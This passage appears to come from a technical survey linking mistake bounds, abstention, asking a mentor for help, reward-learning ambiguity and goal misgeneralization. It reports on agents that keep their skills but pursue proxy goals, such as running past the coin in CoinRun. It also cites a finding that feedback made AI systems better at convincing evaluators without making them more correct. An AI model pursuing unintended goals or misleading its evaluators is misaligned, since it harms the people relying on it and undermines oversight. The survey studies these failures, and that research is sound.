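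Each branching point in their extended mistake trees has an instance and two branches, one for each label, and one of the branches is marked. If the learner predicts a label, the adversary announces the other one. If the learner abstains, the adversary announces the label on the marked branch. As in Littlestone's trees, the hypothesis at the end of a path fits all the labels along it, but the paths may differ in length. The extended Littlestone dimension ELdim(H, k) is the largest m for which some tree has at least m steps on every path that involves at most k mistakes. If there is no largest m, the dimension is infinite.

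In the sorting machine example with eight cut-offs and no inspector, if k is 0, the adversary can send parcels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7 kilograms and mark each one "rejected". The learner has to abstain on all seven, so ELdim(H, 0) is 7. A learner permitted one mistake could avoid these abstentions by predicting "rejected" each time. The adversary could contradict that prediction only by announcing an acceptance, which would reveal the cut-off.

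Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal learner compares the possible outcomes of predicting each label and of abstaining. If it predicts a label and is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted the other label survive, and it can make one fewer mistake from then on. If it abstains, either group may survive, but the number of mistakes it can still make stays the same. The learner computes the extended dimension in each case and chooses the option with the smallest worst case.

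Suppose this learner may make one mistake with the eight cut-offs, and the first parcel weighs 4 kilograms, which splits them evenly. If it predicts wrongly, four cut-offs remain and it may make no more mistakes, so it could then abstain three times, for a total of four rounds with a mistake or an abstention. The learner abstains instead, because four cut-offs then remain and it may still make one mistake, which limits the rest of the game to two such rounds, for a total of three.

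The machine rejects the parcel, leaving cut-offs 5 to 8. The next parcel weighs 6 kilograms. Predicting and abstaining are now equally good, and the learner predicts "accepted". The machine rejects this parcel too, so the cut-off is 7 or 8. The learner is allowed no more mistakes, so it abstains on a 7-kilogram parcel, and the machine's response reveals the cut-off. The learner has made one mistake and abstained twice. Halving could have made three mistakes on the same parcels.

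For n cut-offs, ELdim(H, k) is the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ n,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of t. No class of n hypotheses has a larger dimension. For 1,024 cut-offs, the formula gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Largest total of mistakes and abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 |

The total cannot fall below ten, the class's Littlestone dimension. A learner can therefore cut its mistakes from ten, the classical worst case, to five without increasing the total. Most of the increase comes from ruling out the last mistake.

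In infinite classes, allowing one fewer mistake can raise the number of abstentions needed from zero to an unbounded number. Suppose an endless row of lockers contains up to three prizes. A learner that may make three mistakes can answer "empty" for every new locker and never abstain. If it may make only two, the adversary can force any number of abstentions.

The same example also covers the case where no hypothesis fits exactly. Suppose the class contains only the hypothesis "every locker is empty", and the truth departs from it at up to three lockers. No learner can then guarantee fewer than three mistakes with a limited number of abstentions. In general, if the truth departs from some hypothesis in a finite class H on at most l instances, Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner must be allowed k ≥ l mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions then total at most e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1−l)).

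### Inputs that an adversary slips in

With real-valued cut-offs, the adversary can force endless abstentions the same way it can force endless mistakes. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) limits the adversary's control over the instances. Clean instances come independently from a fixed distribution, and the adversary may inject any number of others among them. All labels are correct, but the learner does not see which instances the adversary injected. Mistakes count in every round, while abstentions count only on clean instances. For example, a doctor should be able to decline a bizarre case without penalty, but not a routine one.

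For real-valued cut-offs, the learner never errs if it abstains whenever a parcel's weight lies between those of the heaviest rejected parcel and the lightest accepted one. The nth clean parcel can fall into this gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier clean parcel on its side, which has probability at most 2/n. Adding these probabilities gives an average of fewer than 20 abstentions over 10,000 clean parcels. Injected parcels don't increase the number of abstentions on clean parcels, because their labels can only narrow the gap.

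This cautious rule abstains too often on other classes. If visits are spread evenly over a million lockers, it abstains on nearly all of the first 10,000 visits, although answering "empty" every time would lead to at most one mistake. Goel and colleagues therefore use a finer measure of uncertainty. A class shatters a group of instances if its hypotheses label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest group it shatters. For cut-offs, d is 1, because a single weight can receive either label but no cut-off accepts the lighter of two parcels and rejects the heavier.

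If the learner knows the distribution of clean instances, Goel and colleagues' algorithm makes on the order of d² log N mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean instances on average. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce the dependence on d. For any β > 0, their learner makes at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

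mistakes and abstains on at most 2N/β clean instances on average. With d = 1, N = 10,000 and β = N, that is 32 mistakes and two clean abstentions.

Their learner computes a score for the surviving hypotheses,

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where ρ_k is the probability that the survivors shatter k random clean instances, and ρ₀ is 1. For each new instance, it works out what the score would become under either label. If both labels would leave at least three quarters of Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher score, so a mistake multiplies Θ by less than 3/4. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and cannot fall below 1, this limits the number of mistakes.

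We still need to show that the learner rarely abstains on a clean instance. When it abstains, the scores under the two labels add up to at least 1.5Θ. Only groups that the survivors shatter under both labels count twice, so these groups contribute at least Θ/2. Adding the new instance to any of these groups forms a larger shattered group, which has β times the weight in the score. For a random clean instance, the double-counted groups therefore contribute at most Θ/β on average, so their contribution reaches Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β.

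A learner that doesn't know the distribution cannot compute these probabilities, and its past data may be full of injected instances. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some class with d = 1, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean instances must then be at least of order √N. In their construction, the learner has a chance of order 1/√N of making an error in every round, whether it predicts or abstains.

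*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d. It applies to an adversary that fixes its injections in advance. Over N rounds, the learner makes at most N^(3α) mistakes and N^(1−α) clean abstentions, up to factors that depend on d and log N, for any α between 0 and 1/3. Both bounds are about N^(3/4) when α is 1/4. Blanchard and colleagues improve this to order N^α mistakes and dN^(1−α) clean abstentions, and show that no learner can do better on some classes. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the bound when mistakes and clean abstentions are balanced falls from about 32,000 of each to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

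An adversary that reacts to the learner is harder to handle. Both papers give guarantees for this case only when the class has additional structure, as linear classifiers do. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Even a small mistake bound offers little protection if a single mistake can be catastrophic. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds is only 37%. The learner never observes these probabilities. When it asks for help, the mentor's action replaces its own in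 that round, and seeing that action is the only feedback it gets.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero while the learner asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. To achieve this, they assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe on a similar input as the mentor's choice there. The difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs.

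The assumption alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose the inputs fall into many narrow sections, and in each section either of two actions may be the safe one. Asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

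The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too narrowly. The algorithm chooses among policies by weighted voting. It asks the mentor at random with a small probability, to find out which policies match the mentor's, and also when the mentor has never taken the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input. The voting limits how often the learner departs from the mentor, and the second kind of question limits the damage when it does.

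The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If n numbers describe an input, then after N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the bound on regret shrinks like N^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question shrinks like N^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound on questions takes 64 times as many rounds if n is 1, but about four trillion times as many if n is 10. These are upper bounds, and a learner may do better in practice. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, because a learner that copies a reckless mentor exactly has no regret.

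In this model, the learner's actions do not affect the situations on which it is later compared. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes, in which an action can permanently change the situations that follow. Its algorithm works with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. Both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than N.

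### Why a wide set is not an abstention

Predicting {accepted, rejected} is different from abstaining. Under Kosoy's rule, a learner that predicts both labels asserts that both outcomes are possible, and it makes an underconfidence mistake if one of them is not. In the classical game, where each instance has only one correct label, every such prediction would be a mistake. A learner that abstains asserts nothing, so it cannot be wrong. Researchers count abstentions separately or, on injected instances, not at all.

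Predicting a set can also give the user more information than abstaining, which rules out nothing. For example, if a program predicts that the next character is one of four, it rules out the other 124 ASCII characters.

Abstaining and predicting a wide set also differ in what the learner finds out. A KWIK learner abstains to get the label, and a learner with a mentor asks to get an action. A learner that predicts a wide set gets only the label that the adversary reveals anyway. But when hypotheses allow several labels, seeing one label after abstaining may not help either.

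Suppose a learner may predict a set or abstain but must never break Kosoy's rule. (This variant does not come from the papers above.) The learner can be certain of a set only if it contains every label that any surviving hypothesis allows and no label that any of them forbids, so it must abstain unless all the survivors allow exactly the same labels. In the inspector example with a cut-off of either 4 or 6 kilograms, an adversary that keeps rejecting 5-kilogram parcels can therefore make the learner abstain forever. The KWIK bound of |H| − 1 would have allowed only one abstention.

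The bound of |H| − 1 holds again if the learner receives the full set of allowed labels after each abstention, because it can then eliminate every surviving hypothesis that allows a different set. For the two cut-offs, one answer is enough, provided the learner asks whether a 5-kilogram parcel could ever get through rather than what happened to the latest one.

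## Learning an intended goal from data that fit several goals

A machine that learns what someone wants by watching her can end up like the learner with the two cut-offs, because her behavior may keep fitting several goals. Multivalued hypotheses can describe this if an instance is a situation, a label is an action, and h(x) is the set of actions that goal h permits in situation x. Kosoy does not make this connection to goals. Joshi and colleagues come close when they treat expert answers in fine-tuning as demonstrations of an unknown standard, but they study correct answers, not goals.

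Suppose an office robot learns to deliver Dana's letters by watching a clerk, who may leave a letter on a desk or in the tray by the door. Dana sits in room 12 throughout the training and then moves to room 3. At least three goals fit what the clerk did:

| Goal | Permitted while Dana sits in room 12 | Permitted after she moves to room 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana gets the letter | Desk 12, tray 12 | Desk 3, tray 3 |
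| Room 12 gets the letter | Desk 12, tray 12 | Desk 12, tray 12 |
| Either will do | Desk 12, tray 12 | All four places |

During training the three sets are identical, so even a thousand deliveries rule out none of the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a similar condition for agents that follow a policy. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. A lemma in the paper shows that if the objectives also diverge substantially outside those distributions, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one there. The lemma does not establish how likely this failure is.

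### Which guarantees carry over

With three goals, Joshi and colleagues' bound of log₂|H| for the weighted vote allows at most one mistake. After the move, the robot may wrongly take the first letter to room 12, but once the clerk has shown it a delivery to room 3, it delivers there too. With a million goals, the bound allows at most 19 mistakes. It also holds if the robot's actions influence which situations come next, because it allows the adversary to choose each instance in response to earlier predictions.

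An infinite class needs further work. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), which builds on the same vote to predict sequences, defines for each time n the subclass of hypotheses that can restrict the label of at least one instance available before time n. If the hypotheses are goals, a goal would join the subclass only once it has had a chance to forbid something.

The bound assumes that feedback continues. If the clerk stops watching when training ends, the robot may take all of Dana's letters to room 12 after the move. A batch-learning guarantee doesn't help either, because it covers new situations from the same distribution as the training data, and in those data Dana never sits in room 3.

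A machine may instead have to list all the actions it considers permitted, for example so that a person can pick one. Kosoy's rule for sets then applies, with its larger mistake bounds. If the clerk never uses the tray, the robot cannot find out whether the tray is allowed, but it can still deliver letters as long as it can tell which desk the clerk would choose. When it can't, it may need an option that the demonstrator never shows, as in Hanneke and colleagues' example with the hidden label.

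All of these guarantees require the true goal to be in the class. Even a class of a million candidate goals may omit the intended one, and the demonstrations may then eliminate every candidate. The demonstrator also has to be right every time because, as with halving, a single mistake, such as leaving a letter in the wrong room, permanently eliminates the true goal.

People who judge answers rather than demonstrate them can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

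As in the earlier games, shredding a letter counts as only one mistake, even though it can't be undone. The bound also counts mistakes by what the goal permits in the robot's current situation, even if the robot would be in a better situation had it acted well earlier. Learners that ask for help, like those of Plaut and colleagues, can limit irreversible harm, but only under further assumptions.

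### Why behavior does not determine a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible on average. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behavior. Ng and Russell recognized in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behavior. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits anything a person does.

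Amin and Singh later distinguished a harmless form of this ambiguity from a harmful one. Doubling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. The harmful form arises when reward functions lead to the same behavior in the observed situations but different behavior in others, as with Dana's letters. Watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments resolves the harmful form, because the reward functions eventually lead to different actions.

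Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more environments need not help if the demonstrator may be irrational in unknown ways. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, since a planner may ignore the reward and always output π.

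Suppose someone eats cake every evening. She may like cake and choose what she likes best, dislike it and always choose what she likes least, or have no preferences and eat it out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior, however long we watch her.

Choosing the simplest account does not single out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program also yields the policy with little extra code, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of the three accounts of the cake eater needs only a few more symbols than the policy, so all three are among the simplest. A realistic account, in which she enjoys cake, cares about her health and has little willpower in the evening, takes more code. Even that account has a counterpart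 of nearly the same length, with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses it back.

This argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call some of their results semi-formal. More data would not change their conclusion, because they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then any policy it follows will, under some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

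People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree about who is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions, not derived from observation, about planners and rewards. When hypotheses are goals, the rule that every demonstrated action is permitted is such an assumption. Without it, no action would eliminate a goal, and the mistake bounds depend on eliminating goals.

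### Which ambiguities are harmless

If the assumptions about the demonstrator hold, the remaining ambiguity may not matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for this. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be what one wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient exactly when

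f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

For example, suppose a passenger values arriving late at 0 and arriving early at 3, and her taxi company wants to know whether she values arriving on time at 1 or 2. She ranks the three outcomes without error, and her ranking is the same in both cases. The ranking is enough to choose between roads with known travel times. But suppose one road always gets her there on time and another is equally likely to get her there late or early. The second road is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better if arriving on time is worth 1 and worse if it is worth 2.

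A passenger who sometimes makes errors can reveal more. In a common model of noisy comparisons, she prefers the outcome with value b to the one with value a with probability

e^b / (e^a + e^b).

She then prefers arriving on time to arriving late 73% of the time if being on time is worth 1, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2. With enough repetitions, the company can tell these two values apart. Skalse and colleagues warn that this works only if her errors follow the assumed formula.

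In a fixed environment, they find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy, though error-free rankings are a notable exception. The ambiguity matters much more when the environment changes. Suppose that during training a lever opens the left or the right door with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 behind each door, and another gives 3 behind the left door and −1 behind the right. Both average 1, so they fit the same behavior. If the lever later always opens the right door, pulling it is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

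Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any choice of numbers, one for each action in each state, some reward function fits the original data and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards wherever an action's consequences have changed. This holds for expert demonstrations and many other kinds of data, but only if rewards depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the state and the action, one cannot shift reward from one door to the other.

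Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. This raises the question of how many environments a learner needs and how often it will err while learning.

### Bounding how often a machine surprises someone

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) address this problem with a mistake bound in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person's intrinsic preferences are the same in every task and are represented by a list θ* of d unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Each task adds its own known reward. In their example, a reward for parallel parking is easy to write down, but a self-driving car that maximizes it might box in neighboring cars. The preferences in θ* include courtesy towards other drivers.

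In each round, nature picks a task, possibly the worst one for the agent, and the agent proposes a policy. The person checks how much worse the policy is than her best policy, judged by θ* plus the task's reward. If this loss is at most a tolerance ε, she shows nothing. Otherwise the agent has surprised her, and she demonstrates an optimal policy.

The agent keeps a region of possible values for θ* and acts as if the center of the region were correct. Let c be the center, and let x and x* describe how often the agent's policy and the person's policy visit each state, counting earlier visits more heavily. In these terms, the value of a policy is a weighted sum of its visits, with θ* plus the task's reward as the weights. A surprise means that x* is better than x by more than ε under θ*. Under c, the agent thought x at least as good. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes the task's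 reward and leaves

(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

The agent can therefore discard every θ for which (θ − c) · (x* − x) is negative, which is half of the region.

When only one number is unknown, the region is an interval. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a car's owner minds blocking a neighbor, so θ* is −0.6. A free parking space farther away is worth 0, and the tolerance is 0.01. The space that blocks the neighbor saves a different amount of time in each task.

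| Value of the time saved | Agent's estimate of θ* | Agent's proposal | True value of blocking | Range of θ* after the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | Block the neighbor | −0.30 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.5 | Block the neighbor | −0.05 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.70 | −0.75 | Use the free space | 0.10 | −0.75 to −0.5 |

Each surprise halves the range. Another can happen only if the estimate is off by more than 0.01, so there can be at most seven surprises.

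With more unknown numbers, half a region can have an awkward shape. The agent therefore encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose center is easy to work with. This gives back some of the discarded volume, but the new ellipsoid's volume is still at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one's. The region also cannot shrink indefinitely, because no cut removes a θ whose entries all lie within ε/2 of those of θ*. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one shows that the number of surprises is at most

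2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

For ten unknown numbers (d = 10) and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 1,571 surprises. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only about 507 surprises, but doubling d roughly quadruples the bound.

No agent can keep the number of surprises from growing with d. To show this, Amin and colleagues let an adversary draw the entries of θ* at random and test one entry per task. The adversary sets each task's reward so that both decisions are equally likely to be right, given everything the agent knows. One pass through all d entries surprises the agent about d/2 times and halves the remaining range of each entry. The adversary can repeat this about log₂(1/ε) times, for a total on the order of d · log(1/ε) surprises. With ten entries and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 33, ignoring constants, which leaves a large gap between this lower bound and the upper bound.

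If the agent can choose the tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations. It can set up a task in which every state offers a choice between staying put and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. From the person's optimal policy, the agent learns for all states at once whether staying is worth more than leaving. By adjusting the task's rewards, it narrows down every entry of θ* in parallel, and seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The number of demonstrations needed is O(log(1/ε)), with no factor of d.

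When nature chooses the tasks, an agent that is rarely surprised may still not have learned θ*. If every task is the same, the agent can copy the first demonstration forever without learning anything that task does not test. Amin and colleagues show that the agent's estimate of θ* must be accurate once no possible task could cause another surprise, but the agent can't reach that point by itself.

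A person usually demonstrates one run through a task rather than a complete policy. In a version for this case, she points out a bad action and shows what to do from the state where it occurred. One run is a noisy sample, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each cut. This increases the mistake bound by a factor of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, where ε is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000.

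Amin and colleagues prove a mistake bound for inferring goals, which makes their work the closest link between the two subjects. Their paper predates Kosoy's and does not use multivalued hypotheses, but one can restate the problem with them by letting each θ permit every policy whose loss is at most ε. The feedback resembles mistake-known feedback, except that the person demonstrates only after a mistake. The tolerance ε is essential here too, because without it an adversary could keep halving the range of a single number and cause surprises forever, as with real-valued cut-offs.

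The bound assumes that the person evaluates every proposal and always demonstrates optimally. A wrong demonstration can make the agent rule out the true θ*. Amin and colleagues argue that a flaw the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a count of surprises, but the bound therefore does not limit harm that the person can't see.

### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

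Most reinforcement learning uses a network that does not explicitly track the set of possible goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what such agents do after training that fits several goals. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

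Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent remains capable in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal. They compare it to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, although their agents received the correct reward throughout and did not have to infer it from behavior. They do not connect it to mistake bounds.

"Reach the end of the level" is only one description of what the agents learned. Each agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, and kept moving right, away from the place the critic rated highest. Until then, the agents' behavior had fit both "go to the wall"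 and "move right."

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was on the way to the gem. The training data fit both the goal of reaching a yellow object and the goal of reaching a line, so neither choice is an error unless the designer intended one of those goals.

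An agent can also learn an unintended goal that fits the training data imperfectly. In one game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

A little variety in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent also collected coins placed anywhere else in the level.

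### Looking for the cases where goals disagree

One approach is to find several hypotheses that fit the data and ask about a case on which they differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for image and text classifiers. In one of its datasets, every waterbird in the training photos appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so a classifier could label these photos correctly from the background alone.

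The network has two outputs, called heads, which both learn to label the training photos correctly. The method also uses unlabelled photos in which birds and backgrounds appear in all combinations, and it penalizes statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on these photos. Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because both heads could then rely on the background and give opposite answers. Finally, a person labels a few photos on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that is more accurate on them.

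This method was right 82.4% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks. With four extra labels, it outperformed two other methods that had 128. In a test with pairs of images, where the digit and the vehicle each predicted the training label, one extra label was enough to pick the better head.

The method needs unlabelled examples in which the features predict different labels, and at least one of its heads has to be a good hypothesis. It didn't outperform other methods in every test. On a standard dataset of celebrity photos, its accuracy for the worst group was 55%, while the best competing method reached 81% when the researchers used group labels to tune it. Without those labels, the competitor's accuracy fell to 41%, while the new method's stayed at 55%.

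Lee and colleagues relate their work to active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it wants labels for. Their work also seems to closely resemble the problem of choosing among surviving hypotheses, though this is an inference. If only two hypotheses survive, the learner needs just one reliable label to choose between them, but it must be for an example on which they disagree.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead let an adversary search for informative training levels. They first show why ordinary training can fail even if such levels exist. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent is trained to find cheese in mazes, 99% of which have the cheese in the top-left corner. An agent that always goes to that corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average return, so training that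 stops within 0.01 of the best may stop at this agent. In deployment, if the cheese is elsewhere, the same agent may lose almost all of the available return.

Minimax-regret training minimizes an agent's worst-case regret, the most its return falls short of the best possible return on any level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high worst-case regret, because the adversary can restrict its choice to levels where the cheese is away from the corner. When the agent can observe the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. So if training gets within ε of the optimal worst-case regret, the agent's average regret is at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

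Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They trained agents on sets of levels in which between 0.001% and 10% distinguished the intended goal from its proxy, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
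| Levels drawn at random | Pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing (1% for the cheese on a dish) |
| Adversaries that look for high regret | All succeeded with 1% in the corner maze, and some with less |
| Adversary that also edits levels and knows the best possible return | Remarkably robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested |
| The same adversary with an estimate of the best return | Did worse than random levels with keys and chests |

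The last result shows that current methods fall well short of the theorem. With many keys and few chests, an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best return was too low and the adversary missed the levels that mattered. An adversary that can only replay levels also fails when none of them is distinguishing, though one that can edit levels to create distinguishing ones may still succeed.

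Like the adversary in a mistake bound, this adversary picks the worst situations for the current learner. This comparison is an inference, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not prove a mistake bound. They also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, so the designer must have correctly specified what should happen when the cheese is not in the corner. The method makes an agent use information that ordinary training neglects, but if the reward function leaves a question open, someone has to supply a new answer, as in Lee and colleagues' last step.

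### Do a network's biases settle the matter?

A skeptic can object that worst-case bounds allow for every hypothesis that fits the data, while a trained network favors some over others. The CoinRun agent trained with coins in the last fifth of the level supports this objection. Its data also fitted the goal "collect the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end". An adversary could make that the true goal, but the agent learned the more natural goal of collecting the coin, so the designer did not have to rule out every strange alternative.

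The same biases led the agent to learn the wrong goal when the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent rewards. A bias towards simplicity helps only if the intended goal is the simplest one that fits the data, and otherwise favours a simpler proxy.

The choice can also differ from one time to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a test with small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary turns "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary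 produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

The researchers trained models from 80 random seeds on data that fitted both rules, and varied the share of data that favored the correct one. With shares of 10%, 90% and 100%, the models clustered near 0% and 100% accuracy on new sentences where the rules give different answers, so an average over the seeds would describe hardly any of them. The results also depended on model size. With a share of 90%, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%.

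The experiment shows that models with the same architecture and the same mix of training data can learn different rules. Because the models were small and the rules were grammatical, it doesn't show how often a large language model would adopt an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin example, which is clear but involves a system much narrower than a general-purpose one.

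As the objection says, then, a worst-case lower bound does not predict how a particular network will behave. It describes what an adversary could do with the least favorable goal in the class. The upper bounds give no guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent either, because they hold only for specific learners, such as the weighted vote and the ellipsoid algorithm. A designer who relies on a network's bias has to test the network in situations where the intended goal and the other goals that fit the data require different behavior. For Dana's letters, one trial delivery after a change of rooms would be enough, but someone would first have to realize that the room might matter.
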